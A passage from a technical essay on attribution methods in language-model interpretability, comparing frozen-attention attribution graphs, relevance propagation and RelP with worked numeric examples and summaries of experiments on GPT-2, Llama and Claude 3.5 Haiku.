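The third substitution, a fixed error term, makes the match exact. Suppose an MLP writes 5 along some direction and the transcoder predicts 4.2. The error term adds the missing 0.8. It still adds 0.8 if a researcher changes an earlier feature, even though the transcoder's true error would then be different.

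The only remaining nonlinearity is the transcoder features' activation function, JumpReLU. Each feature's pre-activation, its value before this function is applied, is linear in the activations of earlier features, but the function's threshold makes the step from pre-activation to activation nonlinear.

### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has nodes for the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Two features are separate nodes if they are active at different positions, even if they come from the same dictionary entry. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

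A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)^T J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s^ℓ is the decoder vector with which it writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. J_ℓ is the frozen Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the residual stream where the target reads with respect to the residual stream where the source writes. Ameisen and colleagues compute it with stop-gradients on attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs. Because the MLP outputs are held constant, an edge leaves out any influence that passes through a third feature. That influence appears instead as a path of several edges.

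Freezing also gives the Jacobian a simple form. Information can move from one layer to the next in two ways. It can stay at its position in the residual stream, which multiplies it by the identity matrix, or a head h can carry it from position k to position q, which multiplies it by A^h_qk and the head's OV matrix. A path is a sequence of such steps, and the Jacobian is the sum over all paths from source to target of the products of their steps:

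J = Σ_paths Π_steps (identity, or A^h_qk OV_h)

The frozen normalization steps multiply by further constants, which can be absorbed into the OV matrices and the encoder.

For example, suppose there is one attention head between the source features, P and Q, and a target feature. P is active at the first position, and Q and the target feature are at the second. From the second position, the head gives weight 0.75 to the first position and 0.25 to the second. The target's encoder has a direct dot product of 0.5 with Q's decoder. After the decoders are multiplied by the head's OV matrix, the dot products are 0.4 for P and −0.4 for Q.

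| Source | Activation | Weight through the residual stream | Weight through the head | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 4 | none | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Feature Q | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Token embeddings | | | | 0.7 |
| Error terms | | | | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | 2.5 |

The total, 2.5, is the target's pre-activation. This follows from how the target gets its input. Its pre-activation is the dot product of e_t with the residual stream, and the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote. The attention outputs in this sum are, with patterns frozen, fixed linear functions of earlier residual streams. Replacing each of those streams by its own sum, and repeating this back to the first layer, removes all the attention outputs and leaves only embeddings and MLP outputs. Each MLP output is a sum of feature activations times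 decoder vectors, plus an error term. Multiplying out gives one term for each source, and each term is an edge:

h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) states the identity in this form. The corresponding line in Ameisen and colleagues has w in place of A, which must be a mistake, since the sum would not give the pre-activation without the activations. Any bias terms in the encoders and decoders add a constant, which Mazur and colleagues set aside before taking the sum.

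If the target's threshold is 1, removing P or Q alone leaves the target active, with a pre-activation of 1.3 or 1.7. Removing both lowers the pre-activation to 0.5, so the target's activation drops to zero. The edges into the target predict its pre-activation in all three cases, but the target stops affecting later features only when both P and Q are removed.

An edge can also be larger than the value it explains, so its percentage contribution is not a share of a fixed whole. Ge and colleagues studied a feature of GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. At a token that followed the outer opening bracket and an inner pair of brackets, an opening-bracket feature contributed 314.2% of the activation. Negative contributions, chiefly from closing brackets, brought the total back to 100%.

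### The acronym graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with a made-up organization. They gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it output "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary. They use the graph to explain that token's logit.

Three main paths lead to the logit, from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. They all have positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues group them by hand into one "supernode". The features on each word lead to features at the final position that promote an answer with that word's first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These feed features such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit. The edges from the words to the "say" features pass through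 attention heads, whose OV circuits carry the information from each word to the end of the prompt. Each word also has a direct edge to the logit, which represents the part of its effect that bypasses later MLP features.

The model must also represent that it is completing an acronym and that the acronym already starts with N. A separate group of features represents each fact, and both groups have positive edges to the logit.

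The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it mainly affects attention patterns, which their method doesn't explain. This is plausible, since the model has to match the N to "National" to know that "Digital" comes next. But the graph can't confirm this hypothesis, because the word's edges would be near zero whether it played no part in the answer or directed the attention heads to the right places. In mediation analysis terms, the graph shows that the direct effect of "National" is small but gives no information about its indirect effect through attention. The graph doesn't mark this gap, though readers who know how it was built will see it.

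For the other three words, the graph shows what the first step was meant to show, which is what information the heads delivered and how later features combined it into one token. Ameisen and colleagues checked these paths by suppressing groups of features with attention still clamped, and the later features weakened as expected.

### What the method gains

Because the sums are exact, a researcher can calculate how much of a feature's input the graph leaves unexplained. Error terms appear as nodes with edges, so a gap in the dictionary shows up in the graph. In an extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The error nodes made this failure visible, unlike the missing influence of "National".

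The sums also take little computation, since each target needs only one backward pass. Hanna and colleagues contrast this with zeroing features one at a time, which takes a separate forward pass for each. The saving is largest for a single target such as a logit. A full graph needs a backward pass for every active feature, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes compute only the most influential part.

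A third gain is that an attribution graph needs only one prompt, so a researcher can begin without a hypothesis about which words or features matter. Path patching also requires an altered sentence, and earlier methods for finding feature circuits needed a dataset and a measure of performance. An attribution graph still involves a comparison, because each edge compares the source's activation with zero. Zero is a natural baseline for a sparse feature, which is inactive on most text.

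Readers see a pruned graph, which is no longer an exact sum. A complete graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the logits along all paths, using the absolute sizes of the edges. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of that influence and then, in the remaining graph, the edges that account for about 98% of the influence. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500.

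Researchers have since applied the construction to other kinds of model. Yang and colleagues used it on Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text, and found that a picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, though the prompt did not mention them. Mazur and colleagues applied it to FLUX.1, which generates images by removing noise in several steps. Text and image positions share an attention layer, so the graph contains edges from words to image regions when the attention pattern is frozen. Each graph explains one feature at a single layer, position and noise-removal step, and takes about 40 minutes to compute on one high-end processor.

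### One prompt at a time

Defenders of freezing concede that these graphs are specific to their prompts. Ge and colleagues accept that their analysis may not generalize to other inputs and call this a trade-off between detail and universality. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs are valid only locally, and that the field should aim for interpretable units joined by "globally valid" edges. They also report that for some prompts, including simple repetition and multiple-choice questions, most of what a reader would want to know is in the frozen attention.

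Transcoders offer a partial way out, because some of the connections between features don't depend on the prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, the global weight between two features is

V_{s→t} = e_t · Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ

with ℓ running over the same layers as before. Multiplied by a_s, it gives the part of the edge that stays in the residual stream. The part that travels through attention heads has no such constant, since it changes with the attention pattern. A catalogue of global weights therefore leaves out the connections between different positions, unless a researcher adds a separate weight for every head.

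Dunefsky and colleagues did this for one head that was already known to matter. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns higher probability to years after 1737, and the head passes the starting year to the MLP in layer 10. The strongest fixed connections through this head to the relevant features came from features for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so the weights alone were enough to identify the right inputs.

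Weights between arbitrary features are much harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so their encoder and decoder vectors can't all be perpendicular, and almost every pair has some weight between them. Two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, but that weight never affects any output. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights came from features with no clear connection to games. In a sample of 1,000 features checked against about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together.

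Their remedy is to multiply each weight by the source's average activation, with the average weighted by how active the target is:

E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t] × V_{s→t}

The adjusted list for the game feature was much easier to interpret. But some connections with tiny weights now ranked near the top because their features so often occur together, so the ranking partly measures correlation in the text. The adjustment also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the formula gives their connection a value of zero.

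Restricting the domain worked better. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the Haiku features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the global weights among these features made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connect to features for sums ending in 5. Those weights apply to every addition in the set, whereas the graph for 36 + 59 describes only that addition.

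## The case for freezing: it scores importance better than the plain gradient

Other researchers freeze components to get more accurate importance scores. They could find out which words, neurons or heads mattered for an output by removing each one and rerunning the network, but large models have too many parts for this. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. The usual estimate, gradient times input, multiplies each quantity by the slope of the output with respect to it. In transformers this estimate is often poor, and holding some factors constant in the backward pass often improves it. Researchers can test the improvement by comparing the scores with the effects of changing the unfrozen network.

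### Relevance propagation and the gates of LSTMs

The practice grew out of image classification. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divided a classifier's output among the pixels of an image. Their method starts with the output value, calls it relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time. If unit k sums the inputs a_j w_jk, the simplest rule divides its relevance R_k in proportion to them:

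R_{j←k} = R_k × a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik

If a unit has relevance 12 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, the inputs get relevance 8 and 4. Each layer passes on the relevance it receives, so the relevance of the inputs adds up to the output, except for what goes to bias terms and to a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares this conservation rule to Kirchhoff's law for electric current.

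The proportional rule doesn't cover products. LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before transformers, contain many of them. In an LSTM, a signal is multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the signal gets through. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, gave all the relevance of such a product to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its influence in the forward pass, by scaling the signal passed to later layers. This rule treats the gate as a constant weight, so it is an early case of freezing.

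Arras and colleagues (2019) also give a mathematical argument. They model the relevance of the product as a constant times sigmoid(g) · tanh(s), where g sets the gate and s the signal, and expand this function around the nearest point where it equals zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so s must be zero at that point. With no signal, changing the gate has no effect, so the first-order expansion assigns all the relevance to s. However, the argument treats g and s as separate variables, and when one word influences both, removing it also changes the gate.

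Arras and colleagues took an LSTM trained on movie reviews and deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. On sentences the model had classified correctly, deleting the most relevant words reduced accuracy more than deleting words at random or by their squared gradients. On sentences it had misclassified, deleting the words with the lowest relevance improved accuracy most, and using squared gradients did worse than random deletion. This is weak evidence for the gate rule in particular, because a squared gradient has no sign and so can't identify words that count against a class, however the gates are treated. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) gives a more direct reason for the rule, which it adopted because earlier work suggested that relevance propagation performs badly on LSTMs when the gates are included.

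### Why normalization defeats the plain gradient

In transformers, the largest problem is normalization. Let f(x) be a logit as a function of the vector x that enters the last normalization step. Ignoring the small constant ε, rescaling x leaves the logit unchanged:

f(αx) = f(x) for every α > 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives

Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = 0

The left side is the sum of all the gradient-times-input scores, and it is zero whether the logit is 2 or 20. Since x is the sum of the outputs of the heads and MLPs, their direct contributions to the logit, scored this way, also sum to zero.

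Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove the version with ε in *XAI for Transformers*. Gradient times input passes on only the fraction ε / (ε + Var[x]) of the relevance that reaches the output of a LayerNorm step. This fraction is close to zero because ε is tiny, and they call the effect a relevance collapse.

Now hold the denominator at its recorded value s(x*). If the logit reads the normalized vector with weights w, then f(x) = w·x / s(x*), and on the recorded input the scores add up to

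Σ_i x*_i · w_i / s(x*) = f(x*)

which is the whole logit. LayerNorm's other step, subtracting the mean, is linear and needs no freezing.

For example, suppose x = (7, 1), whose root mean square is 5, and the logit is the first entry after normalization, 7/5 = 1.4.

| | First entry | Second entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.028 | −0.028 | 0 |
| Frozen denominator | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
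| Actual fall in the logit if the entry becomes 0 | 1.4 | −0.014 | |

The plain gradient assigns the first entry almost no importance because slightly increasing the 7 mostly makes the vector longer, and normalization cancels added length. Removing the 7 altogether would greatly change the vector's direction, which normalization does not cancel.

The same thing happens when a researcher replaces the vector instead of deleting part of it. If (7, 1) becomes (1, 7), the logit falls from 1.4 to 0.2, a change of −1.2. The frozen estimate is also −1.2, while the plain gradient, which is dependable only for small changes, predicts −0.19. For a logit read linearly from the last normalization step, the frozen estimate is exact whenever the new vector has the same root mean square as the old one, whatever its direction.

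Attention disturbs the sum less. The error arises because an input affects a head's pattern as well as the values it copies, and Ali and colleagues show that it depends on the covariance between attention scores and values. In the two-position head at x = 1, gradient times input assigns 1.71 to x and 0.25 to the constant in the second position, a total of 1.96 for an output of 1.75. Freezing the pattern assigns 1.5 and 0.25, which add up to the output.

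Relevance scores can add up to the right total and still be divided wrongly among the inputs, so Ali and colleagues also tested the scores on nine datasets of text, images and molecules. For text, they replaced every token with a placeholder, restored the tokens from most to least relevant, and plotted the probability of the correct class as they did so. A larger area under this curve means that the scores ranked the important tokens higher.

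| Frozen | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Hateful tweets | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.728 |
| Attention patterns | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.737 |
| LayerNorm denominators | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.777 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.783 |

Most of the gain comes from freezing the normalization denominators. Freezing only the attention patterns raised the score on six datasets, lowered it on two and left one unchanged. When the denominators were also frozen, freezing attention raised the score slightly on all nine. These results therefore support freezing normalization much more strongly than freezing attention.

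### RelP and its rules

Relevance patching, or RelP, applies these ideas inside a network. In activation patching, a researcher replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another prompt and reruns the model. Attribution patching estimates the result from the ordinary gradient, and RelP from a gradient through a partly frozen network. For a component n, an original prompt x, an altered prompt x′ and an output measure L, the score is

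score(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L_frozen/∂n

It needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, the same as attribution patching. Jafari and colleagues list four rules for the nonlinear parts but didn't apply all of them in their experiments.

| Operation | Rule | Jafari and colleagues' tests | Arora and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | hold the denominator | yes | yes |
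| GELU or SiLU | hold the factor that multiplies the input | yes | yes |
| Product in a gated MLP | halve the gradient | in models that have one | yes |
| Attention | hold the pattern | no | yes |

The rule for activation functions also has a precedent in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), which passes relevance through an activation function unchanged. Writing SiLU as x · σ(x) and holding σ(x) constant has the same effect, because the input times the frozen slope equals the output.

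The half rule follows from a theorem of Euler's, which Arora and colleagues use to justify it. If multiplying x by α multiplies f by α^k, then

Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = k · f(x)

Normalization has k = 0, which gives the zero sum derived above. A linear map has k = 1. When the sigmoid in a gated MLP is frozen, the MLP multiplies two linear functions of the same vector, so k = 2 and gradient times input sums to twice the MLP's output. Halving the gradient corrects this.

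Whether the correction improves an estimate depends on what the researcher removes. In the earlier example, two branches output 3 and 2, and their product is 6. If both branches are proportional to x, removing x reduces the product by 6, which matches the half rule's total. Removing only one branch also reduces the product by 6, so for a single branch the plain gradient's estimate of 6 is correct and the half rule's estimate of 3 is too small.

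### RelP against attribution patching

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on the indirect-object task with eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names trade places, and measured the difference between the two names' logits. For each model, they ran activation patching on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and correlated the results with the scores from two gradient methods, attribution patching and RelP. Each cell below gives the two correlations in that order.

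| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
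| Qwen2 7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP wins 23 of the 24 comparisons, some by a wide margin. The two-entry example suggests one reason. Swapping two names probably changes the residual stream's direction more than its length, and a frozen denominator does well in that case. Jafari and colleagues likewise cite Nanda's view that attribution patching fails on the residual stream because the activations there are large and LayerNorm is nonlinear.

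The results in the table are evidence for freezing denominators and activation functions, but not for or against freezing attention patterns, which were live throughout. On Qwen2 7B, the largest of the eight models, even RelP's correlations are only between 0.55 and 0.62.

In a second experiment, Jafari and colleagues looked for the sparse autoencoder features that Pythia 70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They compared RelP with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over several points between two activations. Circuits of about 100 features from either method accounted for most of the model's performance, but integrated gradients took ten steps, while RelP needed no extra passes.

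### Circuits made of single neurons

Arora and colleagues used RelP on Llama 3.1 8B to challenge the assumption that individual neurons are too entangled to make useful circuits, which had led many researchers to train dictionaries. Their main benchmark was also subject-verb agreement, in four sentence patterns. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the altered prompt replaces "secretaries" with "secretary". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of prompts for each pattern and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs.

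The test uses the live model. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they set everything outside it to its average activation and see how much of the logit difference m survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness is the same ratio computed for what is left after ablating the circuit, and it should be 0. Freezing is used to choose the neurons but not to test the circuit, so a good result can't be an artifact of comparing one frozen calculation with another.

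With RelP, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to match this, and took ten backward passes instead of one. RelP also did better when Arora and colleagues measured each neuron against zero instead of using altered prompts.

Freezing accounts for only part of the improvement. Earlier studies had used the MLP's output, after its second matrix, as their neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix. Even with integrated gradients still used for scoring, this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP then closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoder features, but it brought no improvement for autoencoders trained on the residual stream.

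The same method gives weights for the edges between neurons. Arora and colleagues compared a version that includes routes through other MLP neurons with one that uses further stop-gradients to block them. The second version, which measures direct effects, found more faithful circuits, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

They also traced how the chat-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering each group except the one for the general idea of a state changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, turning down one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state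 instead of its capital.

RelP's advantage nearly disappears on larger components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs on five tasks, and scores a method by how far its circuits fall from perfect faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes. For Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report an average of 0.08 for both RelP and a method based on the plain gradient, compared with 0.74 for random choice. RelP did better on the harder set of science questions (0.15 against 0.18) and worse on the easier one (0.15 against 0.11).

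### Tests against removal

Leave-one-out is the most literal measure of a token's importance, because it removes the token, reruns the model and records the change. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare two rules for sending relevance through attention in BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions. The rule from *XAI for Transformers* freezes the attention pattern and so skips the softmax. AttnLRP sends half the relevance through the attention weights and back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

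A poor approximation of attention can give worse importance scores than freezing it. AttnLRP takes more of the network into account than the frozen rule, but on the short SST reviews its correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22, against 0.52 for the frozen rule. On the longer IMDB reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. You et al. point out that AttnLRP's softmax step relies on a linear approximation around the observed scores, which can miss the effect of removing a token completely.

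The layers where freezing helps differ between the datasets. On SST, freezing the attention patterns in the last six of BERT's twelve layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than freezing all of them, while freezing the first six gave 0.29. On IMDB, freezing the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20, and freezing the first seven raised it to 0.30. Even the best of these correlations is too low for a researcher to skip the reruns when the effect of a particular token matters. The comparison also didn't include the plain gradient, so it supports frozen attention over only one alternative.

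You et al. also found a fault in dividing relevance equally between the factors of a product, because the scores then depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first and halving the relevance at each step gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. Multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. In two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders, the scores correlated at only 0.79.

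No conserving rule could match leave-one-out in this example. Setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers the output from 24 to 0, so the three effects add up to 72, but conserved scores must add up to 24. The plain gradient, which is not conserving here, gives each number 24 and matches leave-one-out for all three. Conserving rules divide an output among its inputs, but the effects of removing each input don't generally add up to the output.

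RelP's poorest result comes from *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026). The paper trains a small module that edits the residual stream halfway through a model, so that the model's predictions for a fixed response match those it would make under a different prompt. The prompts ask whether the author of a story was in the wrong, with or without a hint from the user. The paper scores the edit at each token, removes ten edits per response one at a time, and computes the rank correlation between the scores and the effects of removal.

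| Score | Gemma 4 E4B | DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |

RelP predicted the effects less well than the size of each edit did. Several features of the task may have contributed. The researchers computed RelP's gradient with no edits active, but measured the effect of removing each edit while all the others were active. Integrated gradients averaged the gradient over 16 points on the path between those two states. The output measure was a divergence between probability distributions, which is strongly curved, whereas the earlier tests used differences between logits. Attention was not frozen, as was also the case in Jafari and colleagues' experiments. The study gives no score for a plain gradient computed at the same starting point, and that gradient might have done just as badly. The result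 is still evidence against using RelP far from the point where it is computed.

### Neither gradient wins in the two-position head

In the two-position head, removing x (lowering it from 1 to 0) reduces the output by 1.25 when the second position supplies 1. When the second position supplies 4, removing x reduces the output by only 0.5, from 2.5 to 2.

| Value at the second position | Actual fall | Frozen attention | Gradient times input |
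|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.09 |

Freezing is closer in the first case and the plain gradient in the second. For a general value c at the second position, the three quantities are

actual fall = 1.5 − 0.25c

frozen attention = 1.5

gradient times input ≈ 1.5 + 0.206 · (2 − c)

For positive c, frozen attention is more accurate when c is below 2, and gradient times input is more accurate when c is above 2. At c = 2 they give the same score, which is 0.5 too high.

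The plain gradient includes a term for attention, and that term can have the wrong sign. At x = 1 the first position holds the value 2. If c = 1, a small increase in x moves attention toward this larger value and raises the output, so the term increases x's importance score. But removing x drops the first position's value to 0 and shifts attention toward the second position, which makes the output fall less, so the term should have lowered the score. If c = 4, attention to the first position lowers the output both before and after x is removed, so the term has the right sign and leaving it out makes the estimate worse.

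## The case against stopping there: the frozen part is often the explanation

Suppose two separate features take over the two roles of x in the two-position head. A content feature supplies the value 2. A key feature adds ln 3 to the first position's attention score but writes nothing that the head copies. The output is still 1.75. With the attention pattern frozen, the content feature contributes 1.5 and the constant at the second position contributes 0.25, as before, so the key feature contributes 0. But if we remove the key feature and let the head recompute its attention, the weight on the first position falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and the output falls from 1.75 to 1.5.

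Leaving out the key feature matters little here because most of the output comes from the content. It matters more when several positions hold possible answers and the key feature determines which one the head copies. Critics of frozen attention argue that many tasks work this way. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question, where all the interesting logic is in how the model chooses which answer to attend to.

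A plot of an attention pattern shows where a head attended, but not why. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the QK circuit "already legible", since anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, and treats the OV circuit as the opaque half. However, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a growing body of work on why heads attend where they do.

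### Two graphs that show only copying

Researchers who use frozen attention have reported its best-known failures. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". Their attribution graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the "Sally" logit. The graph shows that the model copied an earlier word, but not why it copied "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

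For small attention-only models, researchers could already explain why a head attends to a particular token. An induction head, for example, attends to "Sally" because the token before it, "Aunt", matches the current token. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backward from those older analyses.

Their second example asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter itself and to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues investigated this separately. They found three features that are active on the correct option and showed through interventions that these features matter. They guessed that the final position attends to a "correct answer" feature and copies the letter attached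 to it, but they couldn't test this with the graph.

They write that frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. Both graphs are nevertheless exact.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover the missing step. Like Ge and colleagues, they split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending (query) position and one at the attended (key) position. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each residual vector as a sum of feature activations a_i times feature vectors v_i, plus a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

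score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_i^T W_QK v_j) + terms involving a bias or an error

where i runs over the features at the query position and j over those at the key position. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions.

An attention score can have several independent causes. On a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". Two pairs of features contribute to the attention score between the final "Mary" and the earlier "Sue". The first is a "Mary" feature on the final token and a "token after Mary" feature on "Sue". The second is the features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, are weak.

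The expansion has practical drawbacks. If 100 features are active at each position, a single score has 10,000 feature pairs. The terms sum to the score only if normalization is replaced by a linear version, so this repair of frozen attention still requires freezing something else. In many models, rotary position embeddings also change the query and key matrices according to position, so part of the score depends on information that isn't in the residual stream.

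Other researchers apply the same idea to pieces of the weight matrices instead of activation features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a query-side piece that responds strongly to forms of "to be" but has no causal importance on some of those tokens. It can affect attention only if a matching key-side piece is also active. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines a head in GPT-2 small that works against the correct name in the indirect-object task. The head attends from "to" to "Mary" mainly because query pieces for prepositions and verbs match a key piece for names, and ablating these pieces shifted its attention as expected.

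### Finding the heads behind an edge

A researcher also has to know which heads' scores to explain. An edge in an ordinary attribution graph sums over every path between two features, and the number of paths grows quickly with depth. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of 12 heads or stay in the residual stream, so there are 13³ = 2,197 possible sequences across three layers and nearly 5 million across six, not counting the positions they visit.

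Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by "checkpointing". They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between features in adjacent layers, so no edge can pass through two heads in sequence. The part of an edge that travels through attention is then a short sum over the heads in one layer:

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_t^T O_h V_h v_s) × A_h

Here s is the source feature, t is the target feature, O_h V_h is the head's OV matrix, and A_h is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Each term is a "head loading", the amount that one head contributes to the edge. A_h is still a recorded constant. Head loadings identify the heads that carried the information, and QK attributions then account for those heads' scores.

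Checkpointing loses the linearity that transcoders provided. Information passing from one layer's features to the next can go through the original MLP, and Kamath and colleagues estimate that part with a gradient. They warn that these attributions may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt being studied. They also tried two methods that place features inside or just after the attention layers, but reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

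### Testing the explanations of induction and answer choice

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the end. Their scores combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings, between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, and scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token. They did this only where those heads compute their attention scores, so the heads could still copy the same content from "Sally" if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

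This experiment does in a real model what removing the key feature does in the two-position head. If attention had been frozen, the change would have had no effect. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to alter so many heads because other heads compensate. When they froze the patterns of the remaining heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

They also traced how the "Sally" token comes to carry the information that it follows "Aunt". Another group of heads attends from "Sally" to "Aunt", mostly because first-name features on the query side match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. They did not study the role of position, which probably matters when a text contains several names with titles.

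On the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry the answer generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, and in further tests also added them to option A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. However, they could not fully trace how the model marked 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

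### Heads that check a statement

A third example shows how completely the answer can depend on attention. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to say yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling a banana's color and comparing it with the stated one.

Tracing back from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" leads to one for discordant statements. Both features get strong input from features on the word "banana", and the differences between those inputs don't explain why one set leads to "plausible" and the other to "discordant". The difference lies in which heads carry the information. "Concordance heads" attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and "discordance heads" do so when they clash. Pairing yellow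 with banana raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while pairing red with banana does the reverse.

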